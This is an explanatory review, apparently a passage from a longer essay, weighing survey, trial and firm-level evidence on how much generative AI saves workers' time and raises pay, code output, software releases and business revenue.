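Denmark has the best data for checking such reports against official records. In *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) studied 11 occupations in which chatbots are especially useful, including accountants, software developers, office clerks and teachers. In late 2024 they invited 115,000 people to take a survey, and about 25,000 from 7,000 workplaces completed it. The national statistics office linked the answers to monthly records of each person's pay, hours and occupation up to December 2024.

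Humlum and Vestergaard asked workers how often they used chatbots and how much time they saved on a day of use, and calculated time savings from their answers. Someone who used a chatbot once a week and saved between 15 and 60 minutes counted as saving 37.5 minutes in a 40-hour week, or 1.6%. On average, people who had ever used a chatbot at work saved 3.0% of their hours. The average was 6.1% in marketing, 5.6% in software development and 0.7% in teaching. About 64% of workers had used a chatbot at work, so the average saving across all workers in the 11 occupations was about 1.9%.

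*Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2025), an earlier version of the study, explained why this is much less than the gains of 15% or more in experiments. The typical user opened a chatbot only every third or fourth day. Even on those days, users saved just 6–7% of their time, because most of their work did not involve AI. The experiments also tended to study jobs in which chatbots help most.

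The Danish and US figures can't be combined. Danish users spent about 2.2% of their working hours actively using chatbots and saved 2.8% in that version, which is more than an hour saved per hour of use, compared with 21 minutes in the US. The most likely reason for the difference is that the surveys count different things as use. If someone spends five minutes getting a draft from a chatbot and 20 minutes revising it, and the text would have taken 35 minutes without AI, they save ten minutes. That is two hours saved per hour of use if only the time with the chatbot counts, but 24 minutes if the revising counts too. The total saving is the same either way, provided that the hours of use and the saving per hour follow the same definition.

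Humlum and Vestergaard compared how the pay of users and non-users had changed since ChatGPT came out in November 2022. Users whose employers encouraged AI earned about 9% more than similar non-users, and other users earned about 4% more, but these gaps existed before ChatGPT. The gaps hardly changed afterwards, and the estimates were precise enough to rule out an average effect on pay of more than 2%. The earlier version of the paper, which followed workers only until June 2024, gave a limit of 1%, and some news reports still use that figure.

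This limit is tight for research on pay, but not tight enough to show that none of the saved time reached workers as pay. If users saved 3% of their time and half of that gain went to their pay, pay would rise by 1.5%, which the study cannot rule out. The evidence from heavy users is stronger, because pay did not measurably rise even for people who saved more than an hour on each day of use, or over an eighth of an eight-hour day.

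Workers' answers suggest that very little of the gain from time saved reached their pay. Among users, 97.7% said chatbots had not affected their earnings. The average reported effect was about 0.05% if their employer did not encourage AI and 0.19% if it did. Since the average time saving was 3%, roughly 2–6% of it passed through to pay. A similar calculation in the 2025 version gave 3–7%, with a caution that the official pay data were not precise enough to confirm the figure.

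In *The (Short-Term) Effects of Large Language Models on Unemployment and Earnings*, Chen, Kane and colleagues (2025) compared occupations and found that earnings rose in highly exposed ones after ChatGPT appeared, which seems to contradict the Danish result. Both findings could be true, because the Danish comparison of users with non-users would miss a pay rise that AI caused for everyone in an occupation. Humlum and Vestergaard doubt that this happened in Denmark, where the 11 occupations' share of national earnings stayed at about 20% and 99.5% of non-users reported no effect on their pay. Comparing occupations also has a weakness, since pay in office jobs can rise for many reasons besides AI.

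Flat pay is also weak evidence about output. In Swedish research cited in the 2025 version, about 26% of an individual worker's productivity gain and about 10% of a firm's gain reached the worker's pay. At those rates, if Danish users had turned all of their 3% time saving into output, their pay would have risen by 0.3–0.8%, well within the 2% limit. Humlum and Vestergaard could not check output directly, because their data on company finances stopped in 2022.

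Chatbot users' recorded hours did not fall. At workplaces that encouraged chatbots, total hours in the 11 occupations stayed within 2% of the trend at other workplaces, and hiring and departures hardly changed. These employers therefore did not use the saved time to noticeably reduce their workforce. They must have either produced more with the same staff or lost the saved time to activities that did not raise output.

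### Which office work became shorter

*Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (2025), by Eleanor Dillon, Sonia Jaffe and colleagues, reports a six-month randomised trial of Microsoft's Copilot, an assistant built into email, document and meeting software. The trial covered 7,137 office workers at 66 companies, about half of whom received Copilot. In the second half of the trial, people who used it spent about two hours less on email each week and worked less outside normal hours. Their time in meetings did not change significantly, and the researchers found no clear change in how many tasks they did or which ones.

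An employee can answer email faster on their own but needs other people's cooperation to shorten a meeting. Humlum and Vestergaard describe the trial as evidence that people mainly adopted Copilot for work that required no coordination with others. They add that employers strongly influenced whether people used it at all. A firm can buy licences for everyone and still find that bottlenecks such as meetings and approvals take as long as before.

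The trial provides the best evidence in this section that an office assistant saves time, because it assigned the assistant at random and used software to record what people did. Using records instead of memory matters because people can overestimate how much time Copilot saves them, as other research cited in the 2025 version of the Danish study suggests.

Two hours is 5% of a 40-hour week, a large saving for a single activity, but spending less time on email does not in itself increase output. The trial did not measure sales, and it found no clear change in people's tasks, which suggests that the saved time did not lead to an obvious increase in work. Several authors worked at Microsoft, which sells Copilot, although the random assignment limits how far this could have affected the main result.

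### Where the saved time goes

Most workers say they spend the saved time on other work. In the Danish survey, which allowed more than one answer, 85% of users who saved time moved some of it to other tasks, and 29% did more of the task that AI had sped up. Only 7% took more breaks, and 6% had more leisure.

This is good evidence that most people fill at least part of the time with work, but it does not show how much of the time, because the percentages count people. Someone who spends ten minutes of a saved hour on another task and 50 minutes chatting still belongs to the 85%. Some respondents may also have been reluctant to tell a government survey that they were taking longer breaks. Even when all of the time goes into work, the firm may gain less than the hours suggest, because people tend to do their most important tasks first and a spare hour often goes to something that could have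 waited.

A Korean survey points more towards leisure. Suh and Oh (2026), in *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time*, surveyed 5,512 workers for the Bank of Korea in May and June 2025. Those who had used AI in the previous week saved 3.8% of their working time, equivalent to 1.4% across all workers. Suh and Oh also asked people to rate their current output, with their output before using AI set at 100. The correlation between time saved and the change in output was 0.008, so people who saved more time tended not to report larger gains in output.

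Suh and Oh conclude that workers took the gains mainly as leisure during working hours. Their figures only partly support this, because the share of users' work time spent on breaks and other idle time rose by 1.3 percentage points, which would account for only about a third of a 3.8% saving. The output question may also have confused people, since 36% of users said their output had fallen. Random mistakes in the answers would push the correlation towards zero even if some people turned saved time into output.

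The two surveys are hard to reconcile because their questions differed. In Denmark, respondents selected how they had used the saved time, while in Korea the researchers calculated leisure from reported hours. Neither survey can show what share of an average saved hour becomes leisure. The Copilot trial suggests that some of it does, since people worked less in the evenings and at weekends. That leisure would not show up as idle time at the office, and it makes employees better off without raising the firm's output.

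Some of the saved time goes into checking what AI produces. In Denmark, quality review, ethics and compliance made up 35% of the new AI-related tasks that workers described. For example, legal professionals checked AI-written documents for accuracy, and office clerks made sure that nobody had shared confidential information with a chatbot. Another 26% involved fitting AI into existing work, such as writing rules for its use.

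The 35% is a share of new tasks, not of working time, and most users had no new tasks. About 8% of users had taken on new tasks at workplaces that did not promote AI, compared with about 17% at workplaces that did. The survey therefore gives solid evidence that AI creates checking work, but not of how many hours that work takes. It also misses routine checks, because someone who reads an AI draft before sending it would probably not call that a new task. Users may already have subtracted the time for such checks when they estimated how much time they saved.

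The time spent correcting a colleague's poor AI work is harder to see, because one person saves time and another loses it. If an analyst saves an hour by sending an unchecked AI report and a manager spends an hour fixing it, the analyst can truthfully report a saving even though the firm has gained nothing. Surveys of users' own time savings will overstate the firm's saving whenever this happens.

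The best-known figures come from a survey of 1,150 US office workers by the coaching company BetterUp and researchers at Stanford, published in Harvard Business Review in September 2025. In the previous month, 40% had received "workslop", the survey's term for AI-generated work that looks finished but is of little use. Recipients estimated that each case took them nearly two hours to deal with. If each recipient had one case a month, the time lost would average about 46 minutes per employee across the whole workforce. In the example at the start of this section, AI saves the average employee about three hours a month, so this much rework would cancel a quarter of the saving.

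This is the weakest evidence of the four. The costs are estimates from memory, and the survey did not measure how much time people already spent correcting bad work before AI. BetterUp also sells coaching to employers, so it has a commercial interest in the problem. There is firmer evidence from Denmark that AI can create work for people who do not use it. About 4% of non-users there reported extra work because of chatbots. The share was 10% among teachers, mostly because they had to monitor and respond to students' use of AI.

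## Software development: more code, fewer extra releases

In software development, researchers can check whether time saved with AI leads to more finished products, because online platforms record each step between writing code and publishing a program. Surveys of workers rarely allow this check. Programmers also adopted AI earlier than most workers, so their gains have had more time to result in finished products.

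Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, followed more than 100,000 developers from writing code to releasing software. They estimated that AI tools raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only about 30%. More new apps also appeared in the main app stores, but their downloads and ratings did not rise to match.

### From code to release

Developers on GitHub, the dominant site for hosting software projects, save their work in small bundles of changes called commits. When a piece of work is ready, they open a pull request to ask colleagues to review the changes and merge them into the project. The project periodically publishes a release, a numbered version for people to use.

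Demirer and colleagues studied three generations of AI tools. Autocomplete, which arrived in 2022, suggests code as the programmer types. Supervised agents, which spread from early 2025, write and edit code across several files while the developer watches. Autonomous agents carry out a whole task and produce a finished pull request. To find out who used which tool and when, the researchers combined internal Microsoft records with traces in public projects, such as the settings file that Anthropic's Claude Code reads.

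The researchers matched each adopter with a developer who had been similarly active exactly one year earlier. For example, someone who first used an agent on 10 June 2025 would be matched with someone who had opened a pull request on 10 June 2024. People often try a new tool at the start of a busy period, so comparing them with less busy developers would have overstated the effect of AI. Using matches from a year earlier also avoids comparing adopters with people who were using AI privately.

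The table shows the average change 21 to 30 weeks after adoption. For autonomous agents, it shows only the agent's own work, as a percentage of the developer's previous output.

| Measure | Autocomplete | Supervised agents | Autonomous agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | +228% | +741% | +658% |
| Files changed | +51% | +187% | +52% |
| Commits | +36% | +109% | +34% |
| Pull requests | +11% | +65% | +72% |
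| Projects worked on | +14% | +26% | +14% |
| Releases | +10% | +20% | Not estimated |

The 180% is the sum of the three figures for commits, and the 30% is the sum of the two for releases. MIT Sloan, the business school where Demirer works, described both as gains for developers who used AI over those who did not. But the autocomplete figures come from people who adopted it in 2022 and the agent figures from people who adopted agents in 2025, so no single group showed a gain of 180%. The results for a single type of tool are better evidence that releases rose less than commits. Supervised agents more than doubled commits but raised releases by a fifth.

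Some of that drop may come from a change in the sample. The researchers could calculate a percentage change in releases only for developers who had published at least one in the weeks before adoption, about 12% of the agent users. These developers were probably more active than the rest, and active developers gained less from AI at every stage. Supervised agents raised commits by 217% in the least active quarter of developers and by 62% in the most active. But a fall from 62% to 20% would still be large, and Demirer and colleagues found the same pattern when they analysed developers separately by activity level.

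The figures are also averages of individual percentages, so they can differ from the gain in a firm's total output. If one developer goes from one commit a week to two and another goes from 100 to 110, the average gain is 55%, but their combined output rises by only 11%.

Because developers chose when to adopt AI, the researchers checked their method on Docker, a software-packaging tool that does not use AI. Developers who adopted Docker made 23% more commits in the long run, perhaps partly because they had begun a busy period. A similar error could explain only a small part of the 109% gain in commits from supervised agents. The release figures are less certain. Releases rose by 29% among Claude Code users but hardly at all among users of GitHub's own supervised agent or OpenAI's Codex.

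### More apps, but no more use

The Apple App Store received between 30,000 and 50,000 new apps a month from 2023 to early 2025, and about 100,000 in April 2026. New apps on Google Play had been declining for years but recovered from about 42,000 a month to 60,000. New extensions for the Chrome browser more than doubled between 2023 and mid-2026.

Demirer and colleagues then added up the use each month's new apps got in their first three months. Ratings on the Apple store and downloads on Google Play stayed roughly level between 2024 and 2025, and Chrome downloads continued an earlier decline. On the Apple store, the share of new apps with fewer than ten ratings after three months rose from about 79% to 86%.

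Demirer and colleagues conclude that the additional apps brought consumers little benefit, even through a better choice of apps. The evidence on choice is weaker than the evidence on total use. If the number of new apps doubled while the share with at least ten ratings fell from 21% to 14%, the number with at least ten ratings would still have risen by a third. Someone who switches to a better budgeting app also benefits without spending more time on apps. The researchers could not tell whether the new apps were worse or people hadn't discovered them.

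App stores also leave out software that companies write for themselves or sell to other businesses. The GitHub data cover only public projects, so they miss most of this work too. A study of one company's private records provides some evidence about it.

### A company that ordered a doubling

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized business software company told its engineers to double their productivity with AI within a year, measured by pull requests merged per engineer each month. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analysed the work of 802 developers there between January 2024 and April 2026.

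The company reached its target after ten months. The average active developer opened 44.3 pull requests in April 2026, compared with 21.2 a month in early 2025. Other things changed at the company in that time, so He and colleagues compared each developer's progress after adopting AI with that of coworkers in the same month. This more cautious method put the gain at 46% at April 2026 levels of use. Two stricter methods put the average gain after adoption at 14% and 18%, and neither figure was clearly different from zero. The researchers think these methods understate a gain that grows with use.

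There is little sign that people split their work into smaller pieces, though a target like this gives them a reason to. The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61. The number of pull requests that added features roughly doubled, and the number that fixed bugs grew even faster. He and colleagues could not tell whether the additional fixes were for old bugs or new ones in AI-written code.

Human review grew more slowly than the amount of code. The company's developers produced about three times as many pull requests as before, while the number of people who reviewed them grew by only half. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share on which a person wrote a review comment fell from 39% to 21%. The share that an AI tool reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%. AI-written changes took about 20% longer than others to go from the first human review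 to merging.

The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise. This is good evidence against a sudden collapse in quality, but developers reverse a change only when somebody notices a problem. The study has no data on service failures or on how easy the new code will be to maintain.

Projects that use AI may not all have less human review. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found that in open-source AI projects, people reviewed about 80% of pull requests without visible AI involvement. The rate for AI-assisted pull requests was typically about eight percentage points lower, but the gap disappeared when the results were weighted by contributor.

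He and colleagues also acknowledge that their checks do not show the value of the added code, because they had no data on sales, customers or profits. The company could ship twice as many features without earning more if its customers pay a fixed subscription. Meanwhile, spending on Claude Code rose from $42 to $856 per developer per month between July 2025 and April 2026.

The company was also unusually well placed to benefit because it had no limits on AI spending and many new projects. In projects it had started since 2022, adopting AI raised a developer's output by 44%. In older projects, the gain was 12%, too small to distinguish from chance.

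### The arithmetic of a bottleneck

Code review at this company is an example of a bottleneck, like the wait for a seller's approval in the Alibaba trial. A formula known in computing as Amdahl's law shows how much a bottleneck limits the gain:

overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Here, p is the share of the work that AI accelerates, and s is how many times faster that part becomes.

Suppose a software project takes 100 hours, 30 of them spent writing code, so p is 0.3, though this share varies between projects. The 180% rise in commits suggests that s is 2.8, although more commits are not quite the same as the same work done faster. The 30 hours of coding shrink to 10.7, the other 70 hours stay the same, and the project takes 80.7 hours. The overall speed-up is 100 divided by 80.7, or about 1.24, so the team could finish about 24% more projects in the same time.

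The next table shows how the result depends on the two numbers.

| Share of the work that AI accelerates | Speed-up if that part becomes 2.8 times as fast | Speed-up if that part takes no time at all |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1.24 | 1.43 |
| 50% | 1.47 | 2 |
| 90% | 2.37 | 10 |

Even a tool that wrote code instantly could speed up the first project by at most 43%. Using today's tools on half of the work would speed it up more.

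The speed-up of 1.24 is close to the estimated 30% rise in releases, but this doesn't test the formula, because a different assumption about p would give a different result. The formula also assumes that the remaining work takes as long as before. If the additional code needs ten more hours of review, the project takes 90.7 hours and the speed-up falls to 1.10. A company that hands the review to AI, as the one in the study largely did, removes some of the bottleneck but risks the AI missing something.

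Demirer and colleagues used a more flexible model, in which plentiful code can partly make up for scarce human effort at the next step. They estimated that code is a poor substitute, and that even an unlimited supply would raise output at that step by at most about 59%. They call the model highly stylised and fitted it only to the autocomplete results. It greatly underestimated the gain in commits and pull requests from supervised agents, probably because these agents also help with steps after the code is written. The gap between code and releases may therefore narrow as tools take on more of the process.

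### Other coding trials

The largest gains come from small, self-contained tasks. In a 2023 experiment by Peng and colleagues, programmers with AI wrote a basic web server in about 56% less time. Gains in daily work are usually smaller. In three field experiments with 4,867 developers, those with AI completed 26% more tasks, according to *Engineering Signals of Human-AI Collaboration in the Agentic Coding Era* (2026).

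Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva (2026) estimated in *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* that Microsoft engineers who adopted Claude Code or a similar GitHub agent in early 2026 merged 24% more pull requests than they otherwise would have. The gain did not clearly fade over four months, and it came on top of any benefit from older AI tools, which the engineers already had. The authors work for Microsoft, which owns GitHub, and the measure they chose counts a trivial change the same as an important one.

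The results differ on who benefits. In the field experiments, less experienced developers gained more, while He and colleagues found similar gains at most levels of seniority. Utrecht University's *Productivity of AI use in software coding not equal among users* describes a study that found AI had raised programmers' productivity by 3.6% by the end of 2024, and that only experienced programmers had gained.

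### Slower but convinced they were faster

Counts of commits and pull requests can rise because AI changes how people divide up their work. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) avoided this problem by fixing the tasks in advance. Researchers at METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, asked 16 experienced developers to list real tasks from projects they knew well, then decided at random whether the developer could use AI on each one.

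The developers completed 246 tasks, which averaged about two hours each. Tasks took 19% longer when the developers could use AI. They had expected AI to cut the time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%.

This result is now mostly of historical interest. The developers used models from early 2025 and worked on large, mature projects that averaged more than a million lines of code and had high standards for new contributions. The sample was small, and the true slowdown could plausibly have been anywhere from 2% to 39%. METR (2025) suspected that the slowdown might not hold more widely, but considered the finding that people misjudge their own speed much more robust.

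METR (2026) began a second experiment in August 2025, with 57 developers and newer tools. The ten who had taken part in the first trial now took 18% less time with AI, and the 47 new recruits took 4% less. Both estimates are uncertain enough that AI may have had no effect or caused a small slowdown.

METR considers these estimates unreliable and probably too low. Many developers no longer wanted to do half of their work without AI, so those who expected to gain most from it were less likely to join. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which gave developers less reason to accept the restriction. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they held back some tasks they did not want to do without AI. One said they avoided tasks that would take them 20 hours but that AI could finish in two. Others found it hard to record their time because they worked on something else while an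 agent ran.

*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* tried to correct for these missing people and tasks and estimated a speed-up of about 20%, using assumptions chosen to favour a high figure. METR's first trial may have had a milder form of the same problem. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts*, a participant recalled not submitting important or daunting tasks for fear of having to do them without AI.

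As AI becomes more useful, fewer people will agree to work without it, which will make this kind of experiment harder to run. Researchers may then have to rely more on asking people how much AI helps them, the method that failed in the first trial.

### What this means for self-reports

In early 2026, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, including software engineers and academics. Their median estimate was that AI made them three times as fast but made their work only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, depending on how the question about value was worded. The estimates of speed and value can differ because people use AI for things they would not otherwise have bothered to do. For example, a researcher may build an interactive chart in an hour instead of a day, but the chart may not matter much to the project.

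Even the reported gains in value may be too high. METR looked closely at seven people who reported gains of at least tenfold. It could see the public work of two of them and concluded that both had overstated their gains. METR's own staff, who knew about the earlier trial, gave lower estimates than any other group. The sample was also not representative, since only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied.

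The same doubt applies to surveys of time saved. US workers' answers imply that work takes them about 25% less time with AI, but the developers in METR's first trial reported a similar saving even though AI had slowed them down. It would still be wrong to subtract that trial's 39-percentage-point error from every survey, because Noy and Zhang measured a 40% saving on short writing tasks and the Copilot trial recorded less time spent on email.

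If workers overstate their savings, firms waste less of the saved time than the surveys suggest. For example, if employees report saving 2% of their hours but really save 1%, and the firm's output rises by 0.5%, the firm would seem to have turned a quarter of the saved time into output when it had really turned half. Overstatement would therefore explain part of the gap between workers' answers and the small gains that executives reported.

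## Experiments that gave AI to whole businesses

Some randomised experiments measure a business's sales or profit instead of a person's performance on a task. Owners may still have to report their own sales, but they do not have to judge how much AI contributed, so the results are more trustworthy than an executive's estimate or the 4% estimate for European firms.

The results vary widely. An AI adviser had no detectable average effect on small businesses in Kenya. At an online retailer, the effect on sales ranged from undetectable to a 16% gain, depending on where managers used AI. Start-ups that learned how other companies had reorganised their work around AI earned 1.9 times as much revenue as those that did not.

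These experiments also tested different things. The Kenyan experiment varied access to an AI tool, and the retailer experiment varied whether a particular process used AI. The start-ups all had AI already, so their experiment varied the help they got with redesigning their work.

| Experiment | What one group received | What the comparison group received | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 640 small businesses in Kenya | An AI business adviser | Ordinary business training guides | Five months |
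| Customers and products of one online retailer | A service or text that used AI | The retailer's usual version | One day to two months |
| 515 start-ups | AI tools, technical training and workshops on reorganising work around AI | The same tools and training, and workshops on general business skills | About ten weeks |

### An AI adviser in Kenya

*The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance* (Otis, Clarke and colleagues, 2024) tested whether AI could help people run a business, a far more open-ended task than writing a press release. In 2023, the researchers gave a randomly chosen group of entrepreneurs a GPT-4 assistant that answered questions over WhatsApp.

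The published version, *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, reports no statistically detectable average effect on revenue and profit. An experiment with 640 businesses could still miss a moderate gain or loss, because a small shop's revenue varies a lot from month to month.

The assistant seems to have helped strong businesses and hurt weak ones. Entrepreneurs who were doing poorly before the experiment did nearly 10% worse because of the assistant, while those who were doing well may have done over 15% better. An earlier version of the paper reported a loss of about 8% and stated the gain as definite. The evidence that the two groups responded differently is therefore firmer than the evidence that strong businesses gained.

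These percentages are more reliable than the similar ones in the consulting experiment, because Otis and colleagues compared weak businesses that had the assistant with weak ones that did not.

If half of the businesses lose 10% and the other half gain 15%, the average gain is only 2.5%, which an experiment could easily fail to detect. Total sales could rise by more, because the stronger businesses are probably larger. If they sold three times as much as the weaker ones, combined sales would rise by almost 9%.

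This reverses the pattern in the experiments on writing and customer support, where weaker workers gained most. Otis and colleagues found that strong and weak entrepreneurs asked similar questions and received similar advice but acted on different parts of it, which is a plausible reason for the reversal. Someone who needs a press release can send the AI's version unchanged, but an entrepreneur who receives five suggestions has to judge which of them suit the business. The evidence for this explanation is weaker than the evidence for the effects, because the researchers randomly assigned access to the assistant but not which advice the entrepreneurs followed.

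### AI in different parts of an online retailer

Fang, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI and Sales Productivity*, reported seven experiments run between September 2023 and June 2024 at a large platform that sells goods across borders. The platform randomly divided customers into groups in six experiments and products in the other. The table shows the five experiments for which the researchers had sales data, with figures from the paper's June 2026 revision. The last column gives 95% confidence intervals calculated from the paper's standard errors.

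| Use of AI | Comparison group | Length | Change in sales | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot for questions before a purchase | A notice that no help was available | Two months | +16.3% | +5.0% to +27.6% |
| Interpreting searches in Arabic, Japanese and Polish | Basic translation of searches | Nine days per language | +2.9% | +0.1% to +5.7% |
| Writing product descriptions | The existing descriptions, if there were any | One week per language | +2.1% | +0.4% to +3.8% |
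| Writing marketing messages for phones | Messages by staff | One day | +1.6% | −4.8% to +8.0% |
| Rewriting titles of Google adverts | The sellers' own titles | 12 days | −4.5% | −12.3% to +3.3% |

The 16.3% gain is in average spending among about 45,000 customers who asked a question before deciding whether to buy one of the platform's own products, not in the platform's total sales. Their average spending rose from about $1.68 to $1.95 because the share who bought something rose from 6.0% to 7.3%. Those who bought did not spend measurably more.

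The comparison was also between help and no help, because the platform kept its few human agents for problems after a sale and gave the comparison group only an automatic notice. In a further test, the chatbot did about as well as human agents. Combining the chatbot with human agents brought in 11.5% more sales than human agents alone, although the statistical evidence for that difference is weak. Fang and colleagues call the 11.5% a conservative lower bound on the chatbot's effect. But a retailer that already had enough human agents and replaced them with the chatbot might see no increase in sales, and its gain would come from paying fewer agents.

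The two uses in advertising had no detectable effect on sales. In the marketing message experiment, only about 40% of customers in the AI group received messages written by AI, which would have diluted any effect. Slightly more people in that group bought something, but total spending varied too much to show a clear gain. The AI-written advert titles got fewer views and clicks than the sellers' own. Fang and colleagues suspect that the AI, which had not been trained for advertising, left out words that shoppers search for.

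The remaining two experiments measured outcomes other than sales. The platform's own analysts reported that AI raised the success rate in refund disputes by 15% and customer satisfaction with translated support chats by 5.2%. They gave no margin of error for either figure.

Fang and colleagues estimate that the four uses with positive results added about $5 in sales per customer per year. That total includes the marketing messages, whose effect could have been zero. They put the $5 at about 6% of the growth in online retail revenue per user worldwide between 2023 and 2024. If revenue per user grew by 10%, for example, the $5 would be only about 0.6% of revenue. The $5 was presumably a larger share of this platform's own sales per customer, since people also shop elsewhere.

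The annual figure also assumes that effects measured over a few days or weeks last all year. Some customers may only have bought something sooner than they otherwise would have. If so, lower sales the next month would offset some of the gain measured in a nine-day experiment. Fang and colleagues tracked product returns for a year and found no increase, so there is little sign that AI led people to make purchases they regretted.

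These experiments nearly measure what the executive survey asked about. The platform kept its prices and other inputs the same, so higher sales mean higher sales per employee. The experiments do not show whether AI was profitable, because the estimates leave out the cost of developing and running it. Two of the authors worked as consultants for the platform during the project and a third was an employee, but the unfavourable advertising results suggest they did not report only successes.

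### Teaching start-ups where to use AI

The largest effect comes from an experiment in which both groups had AI. *Mapping AI into Production* (Kim, Kim and Koning, 2026) studied start-ups in an online training programme run by the business school INSEAD in autumn 2025. Every firm received credits and software worth about $25,000. According to Nielsen's *Redesigning Workflows for AI*, the typical team had four members, and both groups attended three hours of technical training a week.

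The groups differed in what they learned at a weekly one-hour workshop. The comparison group learned general methods, such as how to define an ideal customer and test an idea. The other group studied companies that had reorganised their work around AI. One of them, Gamma, which makes presentation software, used AI to spot patterns in how people used its product and to generate new versions, so one product manager could keep releasing features that used to require a team. Another, FazeShift, automated the whole process of collecting payments from customers and left people to handle only the exceptions.

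Start-ups that attended these workshops found 8.8 uses for AI on average, compared with 6.1 in the comparison group. They completed 12% more tasks and were 11 percentage points more likely to have paying customers. Their revenue was 1.9 times as high.

Revenue gains were largest among the top tenth of firms. To see how much a few firms can affect the average, suppose 100 start-ups in each group earn $1,000 each, for a total of $100,000 per group. If the workshops help just three of them earn an extra $30,000 each, their group's revenue rises to $190,000. Its average is then 1.9 times the other group's, even though 97 of its firms gained nothing. These numbers are invented but plausible for the programme. *Everyone Has AI. Which Firms are Going to Win?*, from the Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard, describes one start-up that went from no revenue to $40,000 during the ten weeks, with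 four customers.

thinkingaides, in *The Mapping Problem*, a blog post written with the help of AI, points to a chart in the paper that gives the share of firms with any revenue as 48.1% in the comparison group and 46.6% in the workshop group. Only about a third of firms had revenue at the start, so the chart probably describes a later stage. If so, the workshops did not lead more firms to start earning, and the additional revenue came from firms that earned more. That is hard to square with the increase in firms with paying customers.

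The researchers registered their plans as *AI and Early Stage Venture Formation* (2025) before the results were in. Their three main outcomes were the number of uses for AI, an index of the firm's progress and whether the firm was still operating six months later. Revenue was a secondary outcome, so the revenue result is less well established than the increase in uses for AI. The paper came out in March 2026, too soon after the programme to report how many firms had survived for six months.

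Firms in the workshop group also said they needed about $220,000 less outside capital, a reduction of 39.5%, and did not plan to hire more people. Kim and colleagues take this as a sign that AI let the firms grow without a matching increase in resources. However, both results reflect what founders expected to need, not money spent or people employed. A founder who has just heard how little other start-ups needed might lower their own estimate before saving anything.

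### Whether the obstacle is knowing where to use AI

Kim and colleagues conclude that firms gain too little from AI because of a "mapping problem", the difficulty of discovering where in their work it creates value. The experiment supports this fairly well for start-ups. Both groups had the same tools and technical training, so neither can explain the difference. Buteau reports in *AI adoption fails when firms cannot map it to work* that both groups used AI about equally for research and writing, but the workshop group used it more for developing products, planning and automating operations. The gains were not limited to founders with a technical background, which also suggests that the workshops provided something other than technical skill.

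Commentators have drawn broader conclusions than the design allows. The headline on the experiment in *Import AI 452* (Clark, 2026) says that start-ups that adopt AI do better than those that don't, but the comparison group had adopted AI too. Nielsen wrote that this group had failed to profit from AI, which nobody can know because no start-up in the experiment went without it. Access alone may have helped both groups a great deal.

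The workshops may also have raised revenue in ways that had little to do with AI. One of the companies the founders studied was Ranger, which tests software for other firms. It began by selling the service and doing the work by hand, automated it later, and put off raising capital until the end. A founder who copied only the first part of this plan would have paying customers and revenue sooner and would need less outside money, which are three of the effects the researchers found. The experiment tested all the case studies together, so the researchers cannot tell how much each one contributed.

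Kim and colleagues also estimate that each additional use for AI raised revenue by about 26%. This restates the main result and is not separate evidence for their explanation. The workshop group found 2.7 more uses, and a 26% increase compounded 2.7 times multiplies revenue by about 1.9. The estimate attributes the whole difference in revenue to the number of uses, so it would be too high if founders also learned to sell sooner.

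The other experiments suggest further obstacles. The online retailer knew that nobody was answering questions before a sale, but it had no affordable way to answer them in many languages until it used AI. Its managers also thought that writing advert titles was a promising use for AI, but it did not work. That supports the idea that good uses are hard to identify in advance, although testing the AI on a random group of products was enough to show that this one failed. The Kenyan entrepreneurs had a clear use for AI, and their results seem to have depended on how well they judged its advice.

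A company can also know where a problem is and be unable to fix it. At Alibaba, customer-service agents still had to wait for sellers to approve refunds, and a workshop for the agents would not have changed that. A four-person start-up can reorganise its work in a weekend, but a large company might need the agreement of several departments, new software and perhaps a regulator's approval to make the same change. Not knowing where to use AI is probably an obstacle in many firms, but the start-up experiment cannot show how much a large firm would gain from learning this alone.

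Ranking access, placement and redesign by the size of these results would also be a mistake. The Kenyan entrepreneurs used a model from 2023, while the start-ups used far more capable models from late 2025. A start-up with almost no revenue can double it with one new customer, while a large retailer would need millions of additional orders. To compare the three approaches properly, researchers would have to assign them at random among similar firms using the same AI.

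### Sales taken from competitors

When the retailer wins a customer from a local shop, its gain is partly the shop's loss, as with the law firm that took a rival's clients. The economy gains only if the product is better or cheaper, or took less work to sell.

Such shifts can also distort an experiment's estimate of the gain to the firm. Suppose two market stalls each sell 100 items a day, and one gets an AI adviser and wins ten sales a day from the other. They now sell 110 and 90. A researcher comparing them would find that the stall with AI sells 22% more, although its own sales rose only 10% and their combined sales did not change.

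This problem is probably small in the start-up experiment, because the firms came from several continents and few would have competed for the same customers. At the retailer, customers with AI who bought something made up less than 3% of active shoppers, too few to affect what was available to everyone else. The problem was more likely in the test of advert titles, which compared products that could compete with one another. In Kenya, its size depends on how many of the entrepreneurs traded in the same places.

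None of the experiments measured what happened to competitors outside them, but there are some signs that the benefits went beyond sales taken from competitors. Customers who saw AI-written product descriptions returned 3.9% fewer of their orders, which suggests that they chose better, and fewer returns save work for everyone involved. The start-ups completed more internal tasks, such as building products and financial models, but no more tasks such as meeting investors and contacting customers. They seem to have produced more rather than pursued customers more aggressively, although the researchers did not measure the quality of the work.

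Fang and colleagues warn that the retailer's gains could shrink once its competitors adopt AI too. If every online shop answers questions instantly, no shop wins customers by doing so. Executives could then truthfully report that AI had not raised their sales, even though shoppers benefited from the instant answers.

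## Whether the gains are delayed

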